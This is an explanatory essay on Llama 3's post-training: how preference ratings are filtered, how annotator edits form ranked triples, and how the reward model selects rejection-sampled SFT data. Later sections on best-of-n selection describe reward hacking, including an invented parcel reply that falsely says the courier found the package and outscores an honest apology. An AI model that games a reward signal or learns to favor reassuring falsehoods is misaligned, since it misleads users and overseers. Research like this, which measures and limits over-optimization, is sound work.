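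NVIDIA filters by disagreement between annotators, which can give the opposite result from Meta's rule. If three annotators all call a response "slightly better", NVIDIA keeps the pair and Meta discards it. If one annotator says "significantly better", Meta keeps the pair even if others would have chosen the rejected response. Meta doesn't mention collecting several ratings per pair for training, so it may not have been able to filter by agreement.

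Two 2025 methods try to avoid the problem of thresholds. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by preference strength only within a group that shares a scale, such as one annotator's comparisons, so the reward model never compares one person's "better" with someone else's. In simulations that used response time as the sign of strength, the method matched an ordinary reward model with only 61 to 83 percent of the data. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) replaces the rating with a judgment of which of two preferences is stronger. It then uses the score gap for the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one.

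### When both responses are good

A weak rating can also mean both responses were good. As Llama 2 improved, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply from batch to batch, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attributed this to annotators having to choose between equally good responses.

Llama 3's preference training used only pairs that received one of the top two ratings, so annotation would become more expensive if fewer comparisons received those ratings over time. If 60 percent of comparisons qualify, Meta needs about 1,670 to obtain 1,000 usable pairs. At 30 percent, it needs about 3,330. The decline would affect DPO most, because DPO relied mainly on the newest batches, while the reward model could also use strong preferences from earlier rounds.

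What a model learns from the data would change too. When two strong models answer the same prompt, a large difference often means that one of them made a serious mistake. A model trained on such pairs learns to avoid serious mistakes, but learns little about what makes a good answer excellent. The reward model also has to judge harder cases than those it trained on. In rejection sampling, it chooses among several responses from a single model, which are likely to be more alike than the training pairs.

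Meta made prompts harder after each round, used expert models and paired models with different training, which could help keep the differences between responses large. Without the ratings for each round, nobody outside Meta can tell whether these measures were enough as the models improved. Touvron and colleagues had argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model, which would support the filter, but they gave no experiment to show it.

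### Experiments with filtering and weighting

In the closest public test of strength ratings, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained reward models on the same 6,766 HelpSteer2 pairs with three different losses. One was the basic loss, and another added Llama 2's margin. The third multiplied the basic loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", which has roughly the same effect as showing the model pairs with stronger preferences more often.

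On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, models trained with the basic loss or the margin scored 91.5 percent, and those trained with the weighted loss scored 92.7. The margin lowered accuracy from 80.3 to 78.5 percent in the category that compares good responses with great ones, much as Llama 2's large margin had on similar pairs. When the team used DPO instead, all three losses produced chat models of about the same quality.

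These results support Meta's decision to drop the margin, but they come from a few thousand pairs, so they can't confirm that the margin's benefit shrinks as data grows. They offer less support for the filter, because the best reward model was trained on the "slightly better" pairs at a reduced weight, and NVIDIA didn't test a weight of zero.

NVIDIA's next dataset also shows that weak preferences don't prevent good results. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained only on the hedged multilingual ratings scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench, another reward model test, compared with 79.9 percent for the one trained on the English and coding data. On a different test, JudgeBench, the multilingual model scored lower, with 69.4 percent compared with 73.7. Since the two datasets also differed in language, prompts and annotators, the strength of the ratings may have had little effect on either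 result.

Margins have done slightly better in more recent work on DPO. Khorasani and colleagues trained two Llama models on about 36,000 HelpSteer3 pairs and used a separate reward model to judge the responses. Adding a margin for preference strength made almost no difference for the 1-billion-parameter model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO with a margin beat ordinary DPO on 54.75 percent of 800 prompts (95 percent confidence interval, 51.38 to 58.19). Correcting for response length as well raised this to 56.56 percent, and also letting the effect of a rating vary from prompt to prompt raised it to 65.31 percent. The same rating may therefore mean different things on different prompts, which a fixed cutoff can't take into account.

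Other studies measure the gap between responses with a reward model instead of asking people. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses per prompt and paired them at different reward gaps. Pairs with small gaps gave poor results, but none made the model worse than it was before DPO. The best pairs usually had a wide gap but did not combine the very highest and lowest scoring responses. In image generation, *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) found that the pairs with the largest gaps worked best, followed by all pairs together and then the pairs with the smallest gaps. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that DPO learns faster from pairs with a large gap when the model's own probabilities rank the two responses in the same order.

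*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that training on pairs with small implicit reward gaps, which are harder for the model to distinguish, produces better reward models and chat models than training on pairs with large gaps.

These findings can be compatible, because a pair can be easy for a person and hard for a model. Suppose an annotator rates a correct program "significantly better" than a broken one, but the reward model scores them almost equally. Llama 3's filter would keep this pair, and so would a method that looks for difficult examples. A method that selects large gaps in reward model scores would discard it, even though the reward model has yet to learn this distinction. Studies that use model scores therefore provide only indirect evidence for or against Meta's filter. A direct test would train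 on the same human comparisons with and without the bottom two levels, and neither Meta nor any of these studies reports one.

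## Edited responses and the three-way ranking

After rating their preference, Llama 3's annotators could improve the response they had chosen, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback and having it revise its own response. Meta then had three ranked responses to the same prompt, with the edited version first, the chosen response second and the rejected response last.

In the conversation about the late parcel, the annotator chose a two-sentence apology over a four-paragraph reply that promised a refund. The short reply might apologize for "any delay", which would sound evasive to a customer who has waited four extra days. The annotator could change this to "the four-day delay", or ask the model for a more specific reply. Either way, the improved apology ranks first.

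Only "a portion" of Llama 3's preference data has a third response. Meta doesn't report how large that portion is, how often annotators used each method, or how they decided which responses to edit. Meta's separate procedures for tools and images also included edits.

### What an edit adds to a comparison

For Llama 2, Meta's annotators wrote demonstration answers from scratch. Editing a response that the annotator already prefers usually takes less writing. The edited response also comes with two worse responses to the same prompt for comparison, which a demonstration lacks.

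An edit also differs from a critique, which describes a response's problems but doesn't answer the prompt. Llama 3's annotators wrote a kind of critique when they gave the model feedback, but Meta describes using only the revised response. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used both written feedback and edited responses, training one model to give feedback and another to apply it.

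An edited response keeps much of the chosen response's content and ranks first without another comparison. If Meta had instead sampled a third response independently from a model, that response might have been the worst of the three, and an annotator would have had to read and rank it.

### Three pairs from one triple

A triple contains three preference pairs. Suppose the reward model scores the edited response 2.0, the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected response 0.1. The basic ranking loss for each pair is:

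| Pair | Score difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Edited over chosen | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Edited over rejected | 1.9 | 0.14 |
| Chosen over rejected | 1.1 | 0.29 |

The three pair losses average about 0.27. Meta doesn't publish its loss for triples, and the Llama 2 loss it adapted covers only two responses. Averaging the pair losses is the simplest way to extend it to three, but Meta could instead have used only the neighboring pairs or a formula for the whole ranking.

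Adding an edited response changes how training affects the chosen response's score. In this example, the chosen-over-rejected pair pushes that score up with a force of 0.25 (the slope of the loss), and the edited-over-chosen pair pushes it down with a force of 0.31. If Meta added the losses for all three pairs together, these forces would nearly cancel, and training would mostly raise the edited score and lower the rejected one.

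A small share of edits could have a large effect. If annotators edited 100 of 1,000 chosen responses, the data would contain 1,200 pairs, and one in six would include an edited response. With 300 edits, three in eight pairs would include one. The effect would be smaller if Meta gave every prompt equal weight, as it may have done, since it packed all the responses to a prompt into one training row.

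### Whether edits improve responses

The main argument for editing is that it can produce a better response than either model did. A comparison can only pick the better of two existing responses, even if both are poor. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) likens comparison to Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing traits, and revision to Lamarck's theory, in which an organism adapts during its life and passes on the change.

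This argument depends on the edited response being better. Meta assumed it was, and doesn't describe having a second person compare the two versions.

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) directly tests this assumption. Eighteen professional writers edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative nonfiction that language models had written. Twelve of them later ranked three versions of paragraphs they had not seen before, without knowing which was the original, which was a writer's edit and which was a model's edit. The writer's edit came first in 65 percent of the 600 rankings and had an average rank of 1.5. These figures imply that the judges preferred it to the original in 65 to 85 percent of rankings.

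Professional edits were therefore usually improvements, but always ranking the edited version first would have contradicted the judge in at least 15 percent of cases. Ordinary comparisons are noisy too, so this ranking may still be a fairly good label. The result may not carry over to Llama 3, whose annotators may not have been professional writers. They also edited many other kinds of text, where an edit may correct an error such as a wrong date, which is a clearer improvement than rewriting a metaphor.

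NVIDIA had trouble with edits even though it divided the work among several people. Several annotators wrote feedback on each response, and NVIDIA sent the feedback to a separate group of editors. It left out responses that most annotators considered perfect. It also left out those that most considered unhelpful, because an editor would have had to start again.

Wang and colleagues report that many early edits ignored the feedback and changed whatever the editor disliked. These bad edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it. NVIDIA had editors redo them and later used 3,274 comparisons between good and bad edits as training data. The main set contained 14,461 edited responses. Meta doesn't report how many of its own edits failed its checks.

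### Edits to style

An edit can also change only the wording. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, 70 percent of the edits other than deletions kept roughly the same meaning, based on a cutoff the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary. The most common reason for an edit was awkward wording, followed by poor sentence structure. That is natural for creative writing, where style matters a lot. But in a triple, a corrected fact and a smoother sentence get the same label, edited over chosen.

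Editors' habits can make this worse. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) derived a condition under which an edit can count as an ordinary preference. For any two responses, A and B, the odds that people would edit A into B rather than B into A must match how much more likely B is than A under the ideal model.

An annotator who always adds a friendly closing and never removes one would break this rule. Their edits would make it look as if any response with the closing were infinitely better than the same response without it. A reward model trained on enough of these edits could learn to reward the closing itself.

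In NVIDIA's data, editing lengthened code responses by an average of 782 characters, or 35 percent, probably because editors added comments, explanations and code for unusual cases. General responses grew by only 34 characters, and multilingual ones shrank by 91. A reward model trained on the code edits could learn to reward length as well as quality.

Reward models can still learn a lot about writing from edits. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on paragraphs that professional writers had edited. Their best model learned from both the writers' quality scores and pairs that ranked the edited version above the original. It agreed with human judgments on 74.3 percent of a writing benchmark, compared with 60.5 percent for a leading general-purpose reward model. When the team applied experts' edits to a paragraph one at a time, each edit raised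 the median score by 0.2 on a ten-point scale.

But on comparisons from LM Arena, where members of the public choose between two models' responses, it scored 51.0 percent, about the same as guessing. None of the other systems tested reached 60 percent, so these labels may be especially noisy. Still, the result suggests that learning what professional editors would change doesn't teach a model which response ordinary users would choose. This supports Meta's decision to add edits to comparisons rather than replace comparisons with edits.

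### Pairs that differ in only a few ways

The other argument for editing is that the edited reply may differ from the original in only a few ways. The chosen and rejected parcel replies differ in length, tone and the promise of a refund, so their ranking doesn't show which difference mattered. If the annotator changes only "any delay" to "the four-day delay", the reason for the preference is clear.

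D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested this idea with a model as the editor. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta's April 2024 release, respond to 32,000 prompts, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo revise each response with as few changes as possible. In one alternative dataset, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two Llama responses. In another, it wrote a new response, which the researchers automatically labeled as better than Llama's.

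The table shows the gain in percentage points on two sets of difficult questions. The "best method" columns give the highest gain among five training methods, including DPO.

| Source of the preferred response | June questions, DPO | June questions, best method | August questions, DPO | August questions, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision of a Llama response | 0.55 | 7.65 | 5.05 | 5.95 |
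| Better of two Llama responses | 4.00 | 4.65 | 5.20 | 5.35 |
| New response by GPT-4 Turbo | −5.00 | 2.45 | −3.10 | 5.05 |

Revisions produced the largest gains, and the poor DPO results for new GPT-4 Turbo responses suggest that a stronger writer alone doesn't explain those gains. But the best result depended on a new training method that explicitly raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. With ordinary DPO, revisions did no better than comparisons. Each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, which makes all the gains look larger than they would in normal use.

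The revisions also changed much of the text. On average, a response and its revision had a token overlap of 43 percent, compared with 39 percent for two separate Llama responses. Llama 3's feedback method may have the same problem, since a model asked to fix one phrase can rewrite the whole answer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues thought Meta's edits seemed meant to increase differences in quality rather than keep the texts similar.

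### An experiment with human feedback

The study by CH-Wang and colleagues is closer to Llama 3's feedback method, because people identified the problems and the model rewrote its own text. Annotators read long responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, marked passages they liked or disliked, and explained why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from beginning to end. This produced 277 revision sequences with 1,303 steps in total.

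The researchers trained separate models on different pairs from this data. Human judges compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted 263 of these judgments into Elo scores, a type of rating from chess in which higher is better.

| Training data | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| SFT on the final revisions | 1377 |
| Ordinary comparisons of two responses | 1465 |
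| Original response and first revision | 1525 |
| Original response and final revision | 1612 |
| Every pair of neighboring revisions | 1634 |

The model trained on final revisions led the one trained on comparisons by 147 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 70 percent of the time. Marking passages in both responses added only 9 percent to the time needed for a comparison. These results are encouraging for editing, but the sample was small, and the 95 percent interval for the gap between ordinary comparisons and the best model was wide, from 4 to 247 points.

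The two kinds of data also worked best with different training losses. DPO was best for ordinary comparisons, but using it on the step-by-step revisions could make the model's output collapse. The researchers acknowledge they didn't confirm that every revision was an improvement. A half-finished revision can be worse than the original if its style or aims become inconsistent.

Other work has found that DPO can go wrong when the two responses in a pair are very similar. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that training can lower the probability of the preferred response and raise the probability of a response with the opposite meaning. In its experiments, this effect made a model that was being trained to refuse unsafe requests less likely to refuse them. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites earlier evidence that DPO can become less accurate when the two responses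 differ only by small edits. A small difference that people understand easily may therefore be hard to train on. Meta did add a term to its DPO loss to keep the probability of chosen responses from falling.

### Learning from words the model wouldn't use

Human edits can also contain wording that the model would almost never produce. Such text is off-policy, and the model can have trouble learning from it through DPO. The DPO loss depends on how much training has changed each response's probability from its starting value, not on how likely the response is overall.

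Suppose an edited response starts with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and training makes it ten billion times more likely. Its probability is now 10⁻³⁰, so the model will still almost never write it. But if the rejected response's probability is unchanged, this pair's influence on further training has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.09 under a common DPO setting. *P²-DPO* (2026) argues that this effect can almost completely stop learning from the most informative examples. Any particular long response is unlikely, however, so the problem is most serious when an edit contains words that the model was very unlikely to use.

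Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, observed this problem in models that describe images. They used OpenAI's GPT-4V to correct made-up details in the models' responses. DPO barely changed the probability of 200 heavily corrected responses. On one test, the smaller of their two models gave responses with made-up details 22.6 percent of the time after preference training alone, 23.2 percent after SFT alone on corrected and reference responses, and 11.6 percent after SFT followed by preference training.

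Llama 3's feedback method may reduce the problem because the model writes the new text itself. But the model may still be unlikely to produce that text without the feedback, which users won't provide when they ask the same question. Llama 3 also went through SFT before DPO in each round, as in the most successful version of Yang and colleagues' experiment. That only helps if the SFT data included the edited responses, and Meta doesn't report whether it did.

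### Where Meta used the edits

Meta mentions training on triples only in its account of the reward model. It describes DPO in terms of chosen and rejected responses, and doesn't say whether an edited response could replace the chosen one. The main sources it lists for SFT are responses selected by the reward model, synthetic data and small amounts of "human-curated data". Edited responses could belong to the last group, but Meta doesn't mention them there.

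The choice could have made a large difference. Misra and colleagues simulated people editing the output of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the model on the edits with SFT, DPO or both losses together. "Complete" edits followed all of a person's preferences, while "partial" edits followed only some. The table shows how much editing the trained model's responses still needed, so lower numbers are better.

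| Task and type of edit | No training | SFT | DPO | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, complete | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| Summaries, partial | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Emails, complete | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Emails, partial | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

SFT trains the model to copy the edited text, so it works best when the edit is close to ideal. DPO only requires the edit to be an improvement, so it suits partial edits better. But with complete edits to summaries, DPO left the model worse than before training. Combining the losses worked very well for summaries but did nothing for emails with partial edits. Since the editors were simulated, these results show mainly that the best use of edits depends on the task and on how thorough the edits are.

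Meta also doesn't report how it handled the four-level strength rating for edited responses. Annotators rated the difference between the chosen and rejected responses before the edited one existed, and Meta doesn't mention a second rating. If Meta used the original rating to filter out weak preferences, it would have discarded even an excellent edit whenever the first two responses were about equally good.

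## From human labels to training examples: the reward model and rejection sampling

Annotators' choices and edits influenced Llama 3's chat models directly, through direct preference optimization (DPO), and indirectly, through the reward model that selected responses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Through that model, a judgment about a reply to one prompt could affect what the chat model learned to write for thousands of others.

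### Training the reward model

Meta built Llama 3's reward model from the pre-trained checkpoint. For Llama 2, it had started from a chat model so that the reward model and the chat model would have the same knowledge. Meta doesn't explain the change, but it probably sacrificed little of that shared knowledge, because Llama 3's chat models came from the same pre-trained model and Meta wanted post-training to make a model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge.

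For Llama 3, Meta describes a single reward model covering different capabilities. For Llama 2, it had trained separate models for helpfulness and safety, and each did better on its own subject. Touvron and colleagues found that the safety model agreed with annotators on 56.2 percent of helpfulness comparisons, and the helpfulness model on 63.2 percent. Meta gives no accuracy figure for Llama 3's reward model.

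In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data it had collected so far, except the pairs with weak ratings. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared this approach with using only the newest comparisons and with sampling from every round while keeping the total constant. Using all the data worked best by a wide margin. Their experiment was far smaller than Meta's, with 1,000 prompts per round and a chat model of 410 million parameters. It also used PPO instead of rejection sampling, and its preference labels came from a larger reward model instead of human annotators.

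### Several responses in one row

Standard reward model training puts each response in its own row of training data, with a copy of the prompt. The model scores each row separately, and the loss compares the scores. Meta instead put all the responses in one row, in random order, after a single copy of the prompt. For the late parcel, a row would contain the customer's request followed by the short apology, the annotator's edited version and the four-paragraph reply, in any order.

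Putting the responses to a prompt in one row avoids processing the prompt again for each response. An average example in Llama 3's preference data has about 1,042 tokens, of which 284 are the response and 758 are the prompt and earlier conversation. Two separate rows would take about 2,083 tokens, while one shared row takes 1,326, or 36 percent fewer. With three responses, the saving is about 48 percent.

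Meta calls the shared row an approximation to the standard method. A language model processes text from left to right, and each token can draw on everything before it. If the four-paragraph reply comes first, the reward model may give the short apology a high score partly because it is so much shorter. In its own row, the apology would be scored without the longer reply before it. *You Only Judge Once*, a 2026 paper on scoring many responses in a single pass, treats this effect as an advantage because the model can compare candidates instead of judging each in isolation. It also reports a saving of up to a factor of N for N responses.

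The effect could be a problem for Llama 3, because a reward model that has learned to compare neighboring responses might score a response differently when it appears alone. Meta doesn't say whether it later scored sampled responses one at a time or in groups.

The random order prevents a worse problem. If the edited response always came first, the reward model could learn to give the first response a high score regardless of its content. Shuffling also means that responses of every rank sometimes come first, where they are scored with only the prompt before them, as they would be in a separate row. This is true of half the scores in a row of two and a third in a row of three, which may be why the approximation worked. Meta compared the approximation with separate rows and found that it made training more efficient with no loss of accuracy, but Meta published no numbers.

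### Rejection sampling, step by step

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* remarks that the practical details of rejection sampling are poorly documented, including which prompts to use. Meta published some of them for Llama 3:

1. Meta took a prompt that an annotator had written during the collection of comparisons.
2. It sampled several new responses to that prompt, typically between 10 and 30. They usually came from the best chat model of the previous round, but Meta could also use the model that was best at a particular skill. For coding prompts, it used the code expert.
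3. The reward model scored the responses, and Meta kept the best one.
4. The kept response became a target for SFT, with the prompt left out of the loss as for Llama 2.

For the request for a short apology, the latest model might write ten new replies. Four of them could look like this, with invented scores:

| Sampled reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Two sentences that apologize for "the four-day delay" | 2.1 |
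| Two sentences that apologize for "any delay" | 1.3 |
| "Sorry about that." | 0.4 |
| Four paragraphs with a promised refund | −0.6 |

If no other reply scored above 2.1, the first reply would become the SFT target. The annotator wrote the prompt but never saw this reply. Their choice of a short apology over a long one, and their edit from "any delay" to "the four-day delay", affected the selection only by helping to train the reward model. The customer's next question, about the arrival date, could go through the same process with the earlier conversation attached.

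In later rounds, Meta sampled with system prompts that asked for a suitable tone, style or format. For code, these prompts led the model to add comments and choose more informative variable names. For languages other than English, Meta at first varied the temperature at random between 0.2 and 1 to get more diverse responses. High temperatures produced creative answers but also made the model switch languages for no reason, so Meta settled on 0.6 in the last round. It also checked that each response matched the language and script of the prompt before the reward model scored it. For example, a question in Hindi typed in Latin letters should not get an answer in Devanagari.

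Generating up to 30 responses per prompt takes a lot of compute. Meta used a memory-management method called PagedAttention, which let all the responses to a prompt share the stored results of processing that prompt. Meta also set a maximum response length and started a response only when there was enough memory to finish it. Together, these more than doubled the speed of sampling.

Training a model on its own best responses can make it lose abilities. The third version of Llama 2-Chat was trained only on samples from the second, and it became worse at rhyming in poems. Touvron and colleagues then included the best samples from all earlier versions, which they report fixed the problem. Meta doesn't say whether it did the same for Llama 3. For that model's tool use, it skipped rejection sampling because it saw no benefit.

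### What more samples add

The gain from picking the best of several responses depends on how much their scores vary. If the scores for a prompt followed a normal distribution, the best score would on average lie this many standard deviations above the mean:

| Responses sampled | Average best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

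Going from one response to ten raises the average best score by 1.54 standard deviations, or about 0.17 for each extra response. Going from 10 to 30 adds only 0.50, or 0.025 for each. Another 0.50 would take about 80 more responses. A new response helps only if it beats the best one so far, which becomes less likely as the best one improves. When the number of responses, n, is large, the average best score grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 log n.

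The gain from rejection sampling also depends on the standard deviation of the reward scores. If the model gives nearly the same apology every time, the best of 30 will hardly be better than the first. Higher temperatures increase the variety. For a late version of Llama 2-Chat, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3, well above the values Meta reports for Llama 3's multilingual data.

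### Selecting for the reward model's errors

These figures measure scores, while Meta's goal was better responses. Every score contains some error, and the highest-scoring response is likely to be one that the reward model overrated. Among 30 replies about the parcel, one might apologize for the four-day delay and falsely add that the courier has just found the package. If the reward model has learned to favor specific, reassuring replies, it could score this one 2.6, and the reply would beat the honest apology and become a training target.

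*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for a simple case in which each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Choosing the highest-scoring response then raises quality and error in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the increase in score is error. The highest-scoring of 10 responses would then be 1.09 standard deviations above average in true quality, compared with 1.54 for a perfect reward model. With 30 responses, the figures would be 1.44 and 2.04.

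A reward model like this would pick the better of two random responses 75 percent of the time. If it did so only 63.2 percent of the time, the rate at which Llama 2's helpfulness model agreed with annotators, the gains would be only 0.62 and 0.82. These gains are probably underestimates, because some of the disagreements were the annotators' mistakes.

In this simple case, taking more samples never makes the result worse on average. Real reward models can do worse than that, and researchers call the result over-optimization or reward hacking. Gao and colleagues demonstrated it by letting a large reward model play the part of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, used them to pick the best of up to 60,000 responses, and checked the picks against the large model's scores. As the number of samples grew, those scores first rose and then fell. The curve fit the formula

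R = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Here R is the improvement in true quality, and d measures how far selecting the best of n responses moves the output from what the model would normally write. α measures how useful the reward model's scores are at first, and β measures how quickly its errors outweigh that benefit as d grows. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), so a better reward model allows more selection before quality starts to fall.

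The distance d is 1.18 for the best of 10, 1.56 for the best of 30 and 3.16 for the best of 60,000, so one round of Llama 3's rejection sampling was mild compared with the range in that experiment. But the effect can build up over rounds. If SFT taught a model to write like its own best of 30, the best of another 30 would match the best of 900 from the original model, and a third round would bring this to 27,000. SFT doesn't copy that perfectly, and Meta retrained its reward model each round on comparisons of new responses, so annotators could mark down whatever the old reward model had overrated. When Wolf and colleagues simulated such rounds, the reward models became more robust, but a little over-optimization remained after four rounds.

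### Recent evidence from best-of-n selection

Rejection sampling keeps only the response that the reward model scores highest. With 10 samples, the chosen response comes from the highest-scoring tenth of the language model's output 65 percent of the time, and with 30 samples, 96 percent of the time. A reward model that ranks most responses well can therefore still select poor training examples if it is wrong about the responses it scores highest.

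*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest test to Llama 3's range. It had 13 reward models choose among up to 32 responses on five kinds of task with checkable answers. In 59 of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct at least as often as the average response. The other six pairings all involved writing code. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked when it chose between two programs and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy even with two programs to choose from. By 32, Nemotron-340B had lowered it by 7.6 points, Starling-7B by 16.5 and InternLM2-7B by 17.1.

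Nemotron-340B's failure shows that size alone doesn't protect a reward model. Gui and colleagues also show mathematically that the benefit of drawing more samples depends on the pattern of the reward model's errors. If very large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution, more samples keep helping. If they are somewhat more common, the benefit levels off, but selection still beats picking at random. If they are much more common, extreme scores eventually stop reflecting quality, and selection does no better than a random pick. It can do worse than random if the errors are largest for bad responses.

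Selecting from more samples can make the chosen answer worse. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 responses from one of Meta's small chat models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy on grade-school math problems peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 samples. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. In one example, a long answer with numbered steps calculated half of the wrong person's laundry, yet it scored higher than 99.8 percent of responses. Subtracting a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar-looking responses limited the fall on the math problems to 1.5 points. The main reward model in these tests was fairly old, so the results are weak evidence of how far accuracy would fall with Meta's.

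More comparisons also help, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and chose from up to 8,192 responses. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the limit on the gain depends on the smaller of that logarithm and the selection effort d². For the best of 30 responses, d² is 2.4. The logarithm of Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons is 14.2, and it would still be 7.3 if only one comparison in a thousand were relevant to a given prompt. By this estimate, Meta had enough comparisons to support much heavier selection than it used in one round. But the theory gives the best possible result, and a particular reward model may fall well short of it.

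Theory also supports using a moderate number of samples. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that if the reward model ranks typical pairs accurately, no other way of sampling and scoring responses is fundamentally better at winning comparisons than best-of-N with a well-chosen number of samples. Too many samples can still lead to reward hacking.

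Meta doesn't explain why it chose 10 to 30 responses per prompt, and it reports no test for over-optimization in Llama 3. For Llama 2, it compared its reward models with one trained on public data and found no sign that their scores diverged. But Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT was smaller when GPT-4 judged the responses than when Meta's reward models did, which suggests that the reward models somewhat favored responses optimized to score well on them.

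### Who wrote the training text

Rejection-sampled responses went into the SFT data alongside synthetic data and a little human-curated data. Meta reports the final mix by subject:

| Subject | Share of examples | Tokens of context | Tokens in final response |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.66% | 656.7 | 317.1 |
| Code | 14.89% | 378.8 | 374.5 |
| Multilingual | 3.01% | 230.8 | 289.7 |
| Exam-like | 8.14% | 124.4 | 173.4 |
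| Reasoning and tools | 21.19% | 359.8 | 301.9 |
| Long context | 0.11% | 37,395.2 | 740.5 |
| All | 100% | 535.7 | 310.4 |

The context is everything before the final response, and it makes up 63 percent of an average example. It includes the prompts that annotators typed, and the model reads it but doesn't learn to reproduce it. The final response is the target, and in a rejection-sampled example a model wrote all of it.

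The table doesn't show how many targets people wrote. Meta gives a full breakdown by source only for the multilingual data, where 44.2 percent came from existing language-processing datasets, 34.6 percent was translated reasoning data, 18.8 percent was rejection-sampled and 2.4 percent was human annotation from linguists and native speakers. If the multilingual row in the table covers the same data, those human annotations were about 0.07 percent of the whole SFT mix.

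That figure may overstate how much target text people wrote for Llama 3, since Meta describes the human annotations as mostly open-ended prompts and doesn't say who answered them. The existing datasets do include exam questions and translated sentences that people wrote, but for other purposes. The multilingual mix may be unusual, so the share of human-written answers in general English could be higher or lower. Still, the figure fits Meta's statement that models produced the vast majority of SFT examples.

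People's judgments probably mattered more than their share of the text suggests. In early experiments with code, Meta found that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output didn't help and could even make it worse. The model needed outside information, which for code came from running and testing the programs. An apology can't be tested that way, so the information had to come from annotators' preferences, passed on through the reward model.

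### Filtering the selected data

Because models had written most of the data, Meta cleaned it before training. Meta found that some phrases, such as "I'm sorry", were overused, and it balanced the proportion of examples containing them instead of removing all of those examples. The winning reply about the parcel might well begin with "I'm sorry", which would be appropriate there.

Meta then scored the remaining examples for quality in two ways. The reward model scored each example, and the top quarter counted as high quality. A Llama 3 model also rated each example, and those with the maximum rating counted as high quality. General English examples could get up to three points, for accuracy, following instructions and tone, and code examples up to two, for freedom from bugs and for meeting the user's intention.

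The two scores often disagreed. One possible reason is that the reward model's loss sets no zero point. The model could score every response about parcels 5 points too high, which would push parcel examples into the top quarter of the whole dataset. This may not have been a serious problem, since Llama 2's reward scores matched people's ratings of individual responses fairly well. The Llama-based ratings could also be wrong, and Meta doesn't report which score agreed better with people's judgments.

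Meta kept an example if it rated as high quality on either score, because this rule found the largest share of the good examples in an internal test set. If a quarter of the examples passed on each score and the two scores were unrelated, the rule would keep 44 percent of the data, compared with 6 percent if examples had to pass on both.

However, the rule offers little protection against the reward model's errors. The reply with the invented message from the courier was selected because the reward model scored it too high, and the same score could get it past the filter even if its Llama-based rating reflected the mistake. Meta reports how well the combined rule found good examples, but not how many bad ones it kept.

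Meta also rated each example's difficulty, partly by having a Llama model count the separate intentions in a prompt. It grouped similar conversations and ranked the examples in each group by quality multiplied by difficulty. Working down each list, it kept only examples that were different enough from those already kept. In the final mix, it repeated some of the best sources several times and used only part of others.

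Rejection sampling let through some code with bugs, so Meta added another check. It couldn't rely on running the code, because many responses mixed code with explanation or contained only a fragment. Instead, earlier versions of Llama 3 judged whether the code was correct and well written, and Meta kept only the responses that passed both tests. At first this made the model worse on benchmarks, because the filter removed too many responses to hard prompts. Meta then revised some of the responses to the hardest prompts until they passed, which gave the best results.

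## Direct preference optimization on the newest labels

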